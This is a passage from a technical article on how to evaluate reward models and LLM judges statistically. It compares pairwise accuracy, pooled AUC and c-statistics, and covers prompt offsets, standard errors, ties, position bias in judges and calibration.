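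If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, more data makes the estimated score differences more precise but doesn't determine c(x). The loss doesn't change when both scores in a pair rise by the same amount, so no pair directly constrains the offset. A trained network still has some offset for every prompt, which comes from its starting weights and the features it learned for telling responses apart. For example, if it learned to add points for worked examples, both responses to a maths question may score higher than both responses to a request for a joke.

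Offsets are harmless in the most common uses of a reward model. Best-of-N sampling only compares responses to one prompt. In reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and Zhao derives the ideal result:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for the response and β is the weight of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on the same cancellation. The reward implied by its trained model contains an unknown term for each prompt, but DPO doesn't need to compute it because the loss uses only differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt.

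Pooled AUC is different. Suppose a model ranks all K of its pairs correctly, but the offsets are so far apart that any two prompts have completely separate ranges of scores. There are K² comparisons of a chosen response with a rejected one. In K of them the responses come from the same pair, and the chosen one wins every time. The other K(K − 1) are between prompts. There, the chosen response wins if its prompt has the higher offset and loses if it has the lower one, so it wins exactly half. This gives

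pooled AUC = (K + K(K − 1)/2) / K² = (K + 1) / (2K)

which is 0.75 for two prompts, 0.55 for ten and 0.5005 for 1,000. Accuracy is 1 throughout. If the model with 1,000 prompts ranked every pair wrongly instead, accuracy would fall to 0 and pooled AUC would fall to 0.4995.

A low pooled AUC isn't a sign that the offsets are wrong. Suppose a model scores two excellent responses to one prompt 9 and 8, and two poor responses to another prompt 3 and 2. Pooled AUC is 0.75 because the rejected response scored 8 correctly outranks the chosen response scored 3. "Chosen" only means better than the other response in the pair, so a model that measured absolute quality perfectly would usually still have a pooled AUC below 1.

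### When accuracy is an AUC

According to the forced-choice result from signal detection theory, accuracy is an AUC when each pair consists of two independent random draws, one from the positive cases and one from the negative cases. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* also assumes independent observations when it defines the Mann–Whitney effect, which is another name for the c-statistic.

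The same equality holds without random draws if an evaluator compares every positive case with every negative one. Nguyen and colleagues do this separately for four measures of paper quality, such as citations or review scores, so each of the four results is an AUC. The 0.83 they report for their best AI reviewing system is the average of these AUCs (0.87, 0.66, 0.94 and 0.84). They never compare a paper from one measure with a paper from another.

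Preference pairs meet neither condition. The two scores in each pair share a prompt offset, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other but remains as noise when scores are compared across prompts.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the chosen and rejected scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and a share ρ of their variance comes from prompt offsets. Then

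pooled AUC = Φ(z × √(1 − ρ))

where z is the value at which the cumulative normal distribution Φ(z) equals the accuracy. For a reward model with an accuracy of 0.78, this gives the following.

| Share of variance from prompt offsets | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 |

Accuracy and pooled AUC are equal only in the top row. A pooled AUC of 0.60 could come from a model that ranks responses poorly or from one that ranks them well but has widely scattered offsets.

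### Opposite conclusions

When scores are normally distributed, accuracy and pooled AUC are at least on the same side of 0.5. This can fail for other distributions, and a counterexample needs only three pairs.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

The model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 0.667. But a chosen response has the higher score in only three of the nine pooled comparisons (1.5 against 1.0, and 2.5 against 1.0 and 2.0), so pooled AUC is 0.333. That is as far below the chance level of 0.5 as the accuracy is above it.

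Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992 for comparisons of medical treatments. In that setting, each pair is a patient, and the two numbers are how well the patient would do under treatments A and B. Most patients might do better under B, even though a random patient on A usually does better than a different random patient on B. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that guaranteeing that the two comparisons agree requires strong assumptions, such as a treatment that adds the same amount to every patient's outcome. For a reward model, this would mean the same margin on every pair. If that margin is positive, accuracy is 1 and pooled AUC is above 0.5, though possibly only slightly, as in the example with 1,000 prompts.

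Medical researchers still have a reason to use the pooled comparison, because they see how a patient does with a treatment or without it, but never both. They can't calculate how many patients would do better with the treatment, so trials compare treated patients with untreated ones instead. In *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, Even and Josse (2025) warn that comparing every treated patient with every untreated one can favour a treatment that helps only a minority. In their simulated trial, matching each patient with a similar one in the other group led to the opposite recommendation.

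They prefer the matched version because it comes closer to answering whether an individual benefits. The choice also mattered in CRASH-3, a trial with more than 12,000 brain-injury patients, where the traditional comparison showed no statistically significant effect but the matched one showed a significant effect.

Unlike the doctors, an evaluator of reward models has both scores for every prompt, so the matched comparison is exact and doesn't require looking for similar prompts.

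### Splitting the pooled AUC by prompt

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give a formula that separates the matched comparisons from the rest. They divide the cases into clusters, such as groups of loan applicants, and write

AUC = Σ w_ij × AUC_ij

The sum runs over all combinations of clusters i and j. AUC_ij is the probability that a random positive case from cluster i scores above a random negative case from cluster j. The weight w_ij is the fraction of all positive-negative comparisons that come from this combination.

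In their example, one cluster has positive cases scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative case scored 0.4. The other has a positive case scored 0.6 and negative cases scored 0.7 and 0.3. The overall AUC is 8/9, or 0.889, even though the AUC within the second cluster is only 0.5.

In the same example, adding an offset of 0.25 to all three scores in the second cluster leaves both within-cluster AUCs unchanged, at 1 and 0.5. But the overall AUC falls to 6/9, or 0.667, because one of the second cluster's negative cases now has a score of 0.95, higher than every positive case.

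For preference pairs, each prompt is a cluster with one positive and one negative case. All the weights are then 1/K², and the formula becomes

pooled AUC = a/K + (1 − 1/K) × b

where a is pairwise accuracy and b is the share of comparisons between different prompts that the chosen response wins. In the three-pair example, a is 2/3 and b is 1/6, which gives 0.333 again. With 1,000 pairs, accuracy has a weight of one thousandth.

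Sudjianto and Liu treat a low AUC between clusters as a possible sign that one cluster's scores are systematically too high or too low. Such an offset is a fault in a credit model, because a lender has to compare applicants from different groups. But we should expect it in a reward model trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

The formula helps explain a result in *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which reports both accuracy and pooled AUC. DDO-RM is a method for training a language model with a reward model's scores. The paper compares it with DPO on a small model with 410 million parameters. It scores held-out preference pairs with the trained language models, using the average log-probability per token of each response. The results are averages over three training runs.

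| | DPO | DDO-RM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.5238 | 0.5602 | +0.0364 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.5315 | 0.5382 | +0.0067 |
| Mean margin | 0.1377 | 0.5353 | +0.3976 |

Accuracy improved more than five times as much as pooled AUC. In one of the three runs, accuracy rose from 0.5285 to 0.5410 while pooled AUC was 0.5335 for both methods. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.0005, which suggests a test set of 2,000 pairs. At that size, the gain in accuracy adds only about 0.00002 to pooled AUC, so almost all of the 0.0067 gain in pooled AUC comes from comparisons between prompts.

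The mean margin nearly quadrupled, but pooled AUC hardly moved because it depends on the size of the margin relative to the spread of all the scores. If the scores were normally distributed, the published figures would imply that the spread more than tripled too, from a standard deviation of about 1.2 under DPO to 3.9 under DDO-RM.

Some of this spread is probably due to the prompts, because a translation is usually more predictable, word for word, than a story. The reward implied by DPO would remove part of this difference, since it subtracts the response's log-probability under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues score responses without this subtraction. But offsets can't be the whole explanation, because pooled AUC is slightly higher than accuracy under DPO. This can happen when a few chosen responses win by wide margins and many others lose by narrow ones.

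Before each update, DDO-RM subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for that prompt has no effect. The accuracy figures therefore better match what the method is designed to improve.

### Rescaling within each prompt

An evaluator could remove the offsets before pooling the scores. For preference pairs, two simple ways of doing this give statistics we already have.

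One way to make scores comparable across prompts is to subtract each pair's average score from both of its scores. The chosen response then scores m/2 and the rejected one −m/2, where m is the pair's margin. The chosen response from pair i outscores the rejected response from pair j when m_i + m_j > 0, which is the condition the winner-loser c-statistic uses. The winner-loser statistic is therefore the pooled AUC after centring each pair.

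The other is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score for the prompt and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest. With only two responses, the higher score becomes 1 and the lower one 0. A random chosen response then has a score of 1 with probability a, and a random rejected one with probability 1 − a. The chosen response wins outright with probability a² and ties with probability 2a(1 − a). Counting ties as half gives

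a² + a(1 − a) = a

so the pooled AUC after min-max scaling is the accuracy. For the three pairs in the reversal example, the pooled AUC is 0.333 with raw scores, 0.444 after centring and 0.667 after min-max scaling.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) apply min-max scaling to larger groups of responses. Part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses prompts from five existing tests in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from one language model. They dropped prompts where the responses were all correct or all wrong, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were correct. To compute an AUC, they scaled the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 within each prompt and drew a single ROC curve for all the responses, with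 correct ones as the positive class.

This removes the offsets, but with more than two responses it no longer reduces to accuracy. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to an easy prompt and four to a hard one.

| Prompt | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Correct, scaled | Wrong, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10, 5, 4 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 7, 6, 0 | 1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0 |

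Every correct response scores above every wrong response to the same prompt. But when responses are pooled across prompts, the wrong responses at 0.7 and 0.6 outrank the correct ones at 0.5 and 0.4, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. A scaled score gives a response's position between the worst and best responses to its prompt, so a response that is probably correct on an easy prompt can have the same score as one that is probably wrong on a hard prompt.

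A single extreme score can also squeeze the others into a narrow range. If a model scores one garbled response at −90 and the other 31 responses between 8 and 10, the rescaled scores of those 31 all fall between 0.98 and 1.

With about 512 prompts from each test, at most about one comparison in 500 is between two responses to the same prompt, so the AUC in PPE depends almost entirely on how scaled scores compare across prompts. For these data, it could be reasonable to pool the raw scores instead. "Correct" is an absolute label, unlike "chosen", so uniformly low scores on a prompt where most responses are wrong are informative. Min-max scaling discards this information because it gives the highest-scoring response to every prompt a 1.

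PPE also has an accuracy measure, for which Frick and colleagues sample five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response for each prompt. The forced-choice result applies within each prompt here because both responses are drawn at random. The share of pairs in which the reward model picks the correct response therefore estimates the AUC within that prompt, and the overall accuracy estimates the average of these AUCs. Athene-RM-70B had the highest average accuracy over the five tests, at 0.69. For a developer who plans to use best-of-N sampling, this accuracy is the more relevant of the two AUCs.

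### The case for comparing across prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that reward modelling doesn't have to be limited to comparing responses to the same prompt. They want a reward model to put any two responses in the same order as their true rewards, even if the responses are to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require a shared prompt, so they propose that annotators also compare responses across prompts.

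Their main argument is that the labels would be more accurate. They assume that annotators find it easier to pick the better response when the gap in quality is wide. Two responses by the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good. In one of their calculations, which assumes that quality is normally distributed, annotators label 67.5% of such pairs correctly. The figure rises to 72.5% if the variance in quality doubles and to 77.8% if it doubles again.

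Comparing responses across prompts can increase the variance of the quality gap. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, the variance of the gap doubles, which raises annotators' accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that the improvement holds for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of quality, provided that annotators' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

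Enough such comparisons would also determine the offsets up to one arbitrary constant for the whole model, because each verdict depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers the true rewards up to an additive constant. Their proof allows the two responses to come from different prompts. If the data contain only within-prompt pairs, Zhao's result still applies and each prompt has its own constant.

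The weak point is the assumption that every response has a single true quality, comparable across prompts. Annotators may have no consistent opinion on whether a good limerick is better than a passable answer about tax. In the theory, their error rate depends only on the gap in quality, not on whether the comparison makes sense. Some of the extra accuracy also comes from differences between prompts, which best-of-N sampling doesn't use. A correct order across all prompts is sufficient but not necessary for picking the best response to each one, since a correct order within each prompt is enough.

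A common scale matters more to a developer who filters training data with one cut-off for all prompts. If each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset, the filter may keep both responses to one prompt and neither response to another only because the offsets differ. Pooled AUC on preference pairs is still a poor test of such a filter, because a rejected response to one prompt can be better than a chosen response to another. Absolute labels, such as correctness, would give a better test.

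Sun and colleagues also propose a type of reward model better suited to pooled AUC. They train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it was chosen, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. Pooled AUC measures performance on exactly this task. Half of the responses to every prompt are chosen, so an ideal classifier's probabilities average 0.5 for each prompt, which largely removes the offsets. A classifier could therefore have a higher pooled AUC than a Bradley-Terry model with the same accuracy.

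### What each statistic ignores

A classifier can score responses by log-odds or by probability. Both put the responses in the same order, so accuracy and pooled AUC don't change. The two c-statistics based on margins can change, because the conversion is nonlinear and scales some margins more than others.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses scores of 1 and 0 in one pair, and 3 and 3.5 in another. The margins are +1 and −0.5, so the correctly ranked pair has the wider margin. Taking the exponential of every score preserves their order but changes the margins to +1.7 and −13.0, so the incorrectly ranked pair now has the wider margin.

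| Scores | Accuracy | Pooled AUC | Winner-loser | Strong-weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Exponentials | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two versions make different predictions under Bradley-Terry, where a margin of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 0.73 probability of winning and a margin of 1.7 gives it 0.85. Margin-based statistics are therefore meaningful only if differences between scores are meaningful, so comparing a Bradley-Terry model with one that gives ratings from 1 to 10 requires care.

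The table below lists which changes leave each statistic the same.

| Change | Accuracy | Winner-loser | Strong-weak | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to both scores for one prompt | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Add the same constant to every score | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every score by the same positive number | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply both scores for one prompt by a positive number | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
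| Apply a curved, order-preserving transformation to every score | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Add a second copy of every correctly ranked pair | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change |

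## Standard errors, ties and judges that see both responses

A different sample of 1,000 preference pairs would give the same reward model a slightly different c-statistic. Analysts usually estimate this variation with the DeLong method (1988), which gives a standard error for any AUC. For the winner-loser c-statistic, this standard error is too small because the analyst enters 2N rows from only N pairs.

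### Two rows from one verdict

Huo and Glickman don't derive the variance for pairs drawn at random, so the derivation here is our own.

For a pair with margin m, let G(m) be the chance that m plus another pair's margin is positive. The share of positive cells in the pair's row of the table of sums estimates G(m). For model A's six pairs, these shares are 1, 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33, and their average is the winner-loser statistic, 0.722.

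Replacing one pair with another changes a row of the table and also the matching column. Each pair therefore moves the statistic by about 2/N times the distance of its G from the average. The pairs are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up:

variance of c_WL ≈ 4 Var(G) / N

The DeLong method treats the N positive and N negative cases as separate samples. It computes the share of negative cases that score below a positive case with score m, which is G(m), and the share of positive cases that score above a negative case with score −m, which is also G(m). Each class contributes Var(G)/N to the estimated variance, for a total of 2 Var(G)/N. But both classes come from the same pairs, so each pair's sampling error enters twice with the same sign. This doubles the error and makes the correct variance 4 Var(G)/N, twice the DeLong estimate.

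The DeLong standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √2. For a model at chance, whose margins are as likely to be negative as positive at every size, G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with variance 1/12, so the correct variance is 1/(3N). With 1,000 pairs, the correct standard error is 0.018, while the DeLong method gives 0.013. A 95% confidence interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true value only 83% of the time.

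Multiplying the DeLong standard error by √2 corrects it. An analyst can also treat each pair as a cluster. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* documents software for Obuchowski's 1997 method, with several arteries from the same patient as the example of a cluster. Her formula includes the covariance between positive and negative cases in the same cluster, which the DeLong formula omits.

The standard error of the strong-weak c-statistic needs no correction. Each pair appears once, as a correct ranking or as a mistake, so the two classes contain different pairs. For pooled AUC, the DeLong standard error is usually too large. A high prompt offset raises the scores of both responses, which helps the chosen response against other prompts' rejected responses and the rejected response against other prompts' chosen ones. These two effects on the AUC partly cancel. In the extreme case of 1,000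 correctly ranked pairs whose score ranges don't overlap, pooled AUC is 0.5005 for every sample, so its true standard error is zero, while the DeLong method would give 0.013.

In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) explain that the method also requires a model that is already trained and fixed, and test cases drawn independently of each other and of the training data. In their simulations under those conditions, it found a difference between two equally good models about 5% of the time, as it should.

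False positives can be much more common when test results depend on each other. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, applied DeLong's test to results from cross-validation, where each part of the data is used in turn for testing and the rest for training. The false-positive rate was 21% after one round and 77% after 30 rounds. A reward model tested once on held-out pairs avoids this particular problem.

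### Holding the pairs fixed

Huo and Glickman give standard errors for both statistics, but these measure only how much the statistics would vary if the same season were played again. The calculation fixes the number of times each matchup takes place and the true probability that the stronger team wins it, so only the results vary.

If every matchup takes place once, as with most preference pairs, their formula for the winner-loser statistic becomes

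standard error = √(Σ (2R − 1)² × q(1 − q)) / N²

where R is the pair's rank by absolute margin and q is the true probability that the predicted winner wins. The statistic is a sum of independent yes-or-no results with weights of (2R − 1)/N², and q(1 − q) is the variance of each result. The strong-weak statistic is harder because the number of correct predictions varies, which changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Huo and Glickman approximate its standard error with a first-order Taylor expansion.

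The approaches give different standard errors for a perfect model on the earlier mixed test set of 500 easy pairs (q = 0.95) and 500 hard ones (q = 0.55).

| Statistic | Value | DeLong, uncorrected | Same pairs, new verdicts (Huo and Glickman) | New pairs and new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-loser | 0.850 | 0.0079 | 0.0092 | 0.0112 |
| Strong-weak | 0.767 | 0.0129 | 0.0121 | 0.0129 |

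The last column is larger than Huo and Glickman's because a new sample might contain 480 or 520 easy pairs instead of 500. Their figure suits a developer who wants to know how much the result on this benchmark depends on who judged it, but generalising to new prompts requires the last column. Huo and Glickman's formula also requires unknown values of q, and substituting the model's own probabilities works only if those are accurate.

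Huo and Glickman's convergence theorem doesn't carry over directly to reward models either. They prove that the estimated ROC curves approach the true ones if each pair of teams that meets does so enough times. Repeated games make the estimated strengths accurate and bring each matchup's share of wins close to its true probability.

Most response pairs are compared only once. Adding pairs increases the number of matchups but not the number of games in each, so the theorem's condition is never met. Huo and Glickman also assume that, however the teams are split into two groups, some team in the second group has beaten one in the first. Otherwise the best-fitting strengths may not exist. The assumption fails for responses that appear in one pair each, and the winner's best-fitting lead would be infinite. A reward model avoids infinite scores by computing every score from the text with a shared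 network, but those scores aren't guaranteed to approach the true ones.

A weaker result holds for a fixed reward model and independently drawn pairs. As the number of pairs grows, the winner-loser statistic approaches the probability that two random margins have a positive sum. This limit reflects the model's errors, so a larger test set makes the measurement more precise without making the model's scores more accurate.

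### Resampling whole prompts

The formula with Var(G) assumes one pair per prompt. Many test sets have several, and results on pairs that share a prompt tend to be correlated. Suppose 200 prompts supply five pairs each, and the correlation between results on the same prompt is 0.3. The variance of the accuracy is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be for independent pairs, so the 1,000 pairs estimate accuracy about as precisely as 455 independent pairs would.

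The bootstrap handles this without a formula, provided that the analyst resamples prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set.
2. Take all the pairs belonging to each drawn prompt, and take them again if the prompt comes up again.
3. Recompute the statistic from these pairs.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a confidence interval.

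For the winner-loser statistic, the analyst should double the rows only after drawing the sample. Resampling the 2N rows individually would separate winners from their losers and make the standard error too small again. If the model makes very few mistakes, some resamples may contain none, which leaves the strong-weak statistic undefined. With three mistakes in 1,000 independent pairs, this would happen in about 5% of resamples.

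The best evidence for this procedure comes from veterinary testing. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* studies the AUC of a diagnostic test given repeatedly to the same pigs. The repeated tests are grouped by pig, just as pairs are grouped by prompt. In the paper's simulations, the ordinary bootstrap worked only when differences between animals were negligible. Resampling whole animals gave 95% intervals that contained the true AUC at least about 95% of the time.

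Two reward models tested on the same prompts should be compared pair by pair. Suppose one has an accuracy of 0.78 and the other 0.80 on the same 1,000 independent pairs. If the first model alone is right on 60 pairs and the second alone on 80, the standard error of the 0.02 difference is 0.012. Treating the results as if they came from separate test sets would give 0.018, because that calculation omits the positive correlation between the two models' results on the same pairs.

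When two models share a test set, the analyst can compare their winner-loser statistics by subtracting one model's G from the other's for each pair. The standard error of the difference between the statistics is twice the standard deviation of these values, divided by √N. The DeLong method also accounts for the shared test set, but with doubled rows its standard error for the difference is again too small by a factor of √2. In a bootstrap, the analyst computes both models' statistics on each resample and records the difference.

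### When the model gives equal scores

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has no predicted winner. A model that gives every response the same score does no better than random guessing, and its accuracy reflects this only if ties get half credit, which makes it 0.5. Its accuracy would be 0 if ties counted as mistakes and 1 if they counted as correct.

A tied pair usually gets half credit. *IRPM* (2026) explains this as the expected accuracy if coin tosses broke the ties, and *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule, citing RewardBench 2. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend it to sets of four in *IdeaReward*, a benchmark and reward model for research ideas. If the best idea is one of k tied for the top score, the model gets 1/k of a point.

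The winner-loser statistic already handles ties by counting a sum of exactly zero as half. For the strong-weak statistic, Huo and Glickman pick either team as the reference and give it half the wins. So a preference pair with equal scores becomes half a correct ranking and half a mistake, both with a margin of zero. For example, if a model has one correct pair with a margin of 1 and one tied pair, its accuracy is 0.75, its strong-weak statistic is 0.833 and its winner-loser statistic is 0.875. The identity linking the three numbers still holds.

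Dropping the tied pairs would break it, and would also raise the accuracy of a model that gives tied scores. *IRPM* studies a language model that evaluates one response at a time in writing and then gives a score. The larger version of this model ties on 8.2% of pairs on average. If a model with that tie rate were right on 85% of the other pairs, its accuracy would be 0.82 with half credit for ties, 0.85 with ties dropped and 0.78 with ties counted as mistakes. That spread is larger than many differences between competing models.

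Ties are common because language-model judges often use coarse scales. Landesberg's judge, which often tied, could give only whole numbers from 0 to 100. Rounding can also change the c-statistics even when accuracy stays the same. If we round model A's margins to whole numbers, with halves rounded towards zero, they become 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1. Accuracy is still 0.667, but the winner-loser statistic rises from 0.722 to 0.750 and the strong-weak statistic from 0.625 to 0.688. Two judges' c-statistics may therefore differ only because the judges use different scales.

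Asking the judge several times gives finer scores. *IRPM* averages eight scores for each response, which removes most of the exact ties.

Training can make a bounded scale coarser in effect. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score generated images and found that a reward based on Bradley-Terry pushed its scores towards the two ends of the scale. The reward kept growing with the gap between two images' scores, even when the model already ranked them correctly. Two good images that both score near the maximum are then hard to tell apart. The paper's alternative reward stops growing once the gap passes a set margin.

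### When people can't choose

When the human label is a tie, neither response is the chosen one, so the margin has no sign. Huo and Glickman assume there are no such ties, and benchmarks often drop them. The remaining pairs are easier to agree on. In *LegalRewardBench*, leaving out ties raised agreement between two people from 79.2% to 83.9%.

An analyst can keep ties in the data by counting a tie as half a win for each response. Every model then gets half a point for a tied pair, whatever scores it gives. If 200 of 1,000 pairs are human ties and a model is right on 80% of the rest, its accuracy is 0.74. At that tie rate, the rule shrinks every difference in accuracy between models by a fifth. It also doesn't reward a model for giving tied responses similar scores.

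To reward that, the model has to predict ties. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, list the classic extensions of Bradley-Terry that do this, including one by Rao and Kupper from 1967. In that model, a response needs a lead to win:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j − t)))

The constant t is zero or more, and the probability of a tie is one minus the two responses' probabilities of winning. With t = 0.5, two responses with equal scores each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. Ties add a third outcome, which an ordinary ROC curve can't handle. Huo and Glickman suggest replacing the curve with a surface and the area under it with a volume, but they leave this for future work.

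### Judges that read both responses

A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the two only changes the sign of the score difference. Many language-model judges take both responses as input together, and their output can depend on the order.

Suppose a judge reports how strongly it favours the first response over the second. Write this as f(A, B) when A comes first. If the judge adds a constant bonus b for coming first to its real preference d for A over B, then

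f(A, B) = d + b and f(B, A) = −d + b

If d is 0.3 and b is 0.7, the judge favours A by 1.0 when A comes first, and favours B by 0.4 when B comes first. An analyst who ran only the first order and entered the pair twice would record −1.0 from B's side, but running the judge with B first would have given +0.4.

To see how this affects the statistics, suppose Model A's margins are a judge's real preferences, but the judge also adds 1.2 to the score of whichever response comes first.

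| How the analyst runs the judge | Margins | Accuracy | Winner-loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always first | 3.2, 2.7, 2.0, 1.5, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chosen response first in pairs 1, 3 and 5 only | 3.2, 0.3, 2.0, −0.9, 0.7, −2.2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Both orders, scores averaged | 2.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5, −1.0 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The first row is the dangerous case because a judge that favours the first response can look perfect if the data file always lists the chosen response first. Randomizing the order prevents this but adds noise to the margins.

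The remedy is to run both orders and take

m = (f(chosen, rejected) − f(rejected, chosen)) / 2

This margin changes sign when the responses swap roles, so both c-statistics still apply to it. Averaging removes the bonus completely if the bonus is the same in both orders. The pair still counts as one observation for the standard error, because it has only one human verdict even though the judge assessed it twice.

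A judge may report probabilities instead of log-odds. Averaging on either scale gives the same predicted winner but can rank the margins differently by size, so anyone reporting a c-statistic should name the scale. Pooled AUC can't be computed for a judge that sees both responses together, because neither response has a score of its own.

Some judges give only a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict that is the same in both orders and recording a tie if it changes. If ties get half credit, this gives the same accuracy as averaging the results from the two orders, as *LegalRewardBench* does for its generative judges. In the example, the verdict changes with the order on pairs 3 to 6. Accuracy is again 0.67, but the winner-loser statistic is 0.78 because the verdicts don't include the size of each preference.

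*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* reports pairwise accuracy with each pair judged in a single random order. On average this gives the same accuracy as judging both orders, with half as many judge calls. But if the judge's verdict on a pair depends on the order, that pair is equally likely to be scored right or wrong. If this happens on 530 of 1,000 pairs, the random choice of order alone adds a standard deviation of 0.012 to the accuracy.

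### How often the order decides

A rate of 53% is realistic. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. All the summaries were close to a tenth of their article's length, so length could hardly decide the result. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. Here are some of the results, with the net preference for one position calculated from them.

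| Judge and layout | Picked the first both times | Picked the second both times | Total inconsistent | Distance of first position's win rate from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries before article | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries before article | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 9.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries before article | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 15.9 points |
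| DeepSeek-V3.1, article before summaries | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 25.6 points |

DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary in one layout and the first in the other. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bonus in one layout and subtract the same amount in every other layout.

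A judge can have a small net bias and still be inconsistent, as the last column shows. GPT-OSS-120b has almost no net bias because its reversals go both ways and cancel, yet the order of the responses decides nearly a quarter of its verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports only the net figure, which ranges from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It finds less bias in reasoning and frontier models, but the net figure could miss inconsistency like GPT-OSS-120b's.

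Newer models aren't always consistent when the responses swap positions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one data set, and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude-Haiku-4.5's comparisons of summaries were sensitive to order. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one.

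*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency and disagreement with humans depend on how close the two responses are in quality, so a high rate of either may reflect the test pairs more than the judge. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in inconsistent pairs were barely more alike than those in consistent ones. This doesn't contradict the argument, because texts with similar wording and content can differ in quality. Zarei and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to judges choosing by position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality.

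Letting the judge declare a tie can make its verdicts less consistent between the two orders. When GPT-5-mini read the article first, a tie option cut its reversals from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But on another 26.4% it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, so total inconsistency rose to 39.2%.

Zarei and colleagues had judges assess one quality at a time, such as coherence. Having the judges also write an analysis first and letting them declare a tie together cut inconsistency by 44–65% in all eight combinations. However, judges then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and declared a tie both times in 51–67%. The study had no human verdicts to compare with, so the judges became more consistent but may not have become more accurate. With so many ties, both c-statistics would depend heavily on the half-credit rule.

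## Calibration, and which measure predicts training results

Doubling every score a reward model gives doesn't change accuracy, pooled AUC or either of Huo and Glickman's c-statistics, but it does change the predicted probabilities. The predicted probability of the human's choice rises from 0.88 to 0.98 for a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 2, and falls from 0.27 to 0.12 for a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −1.

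Doubling every reward doesn't change which response best-of-N sampling picks. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty, so the language model moves further towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

### Log loss and calibration error

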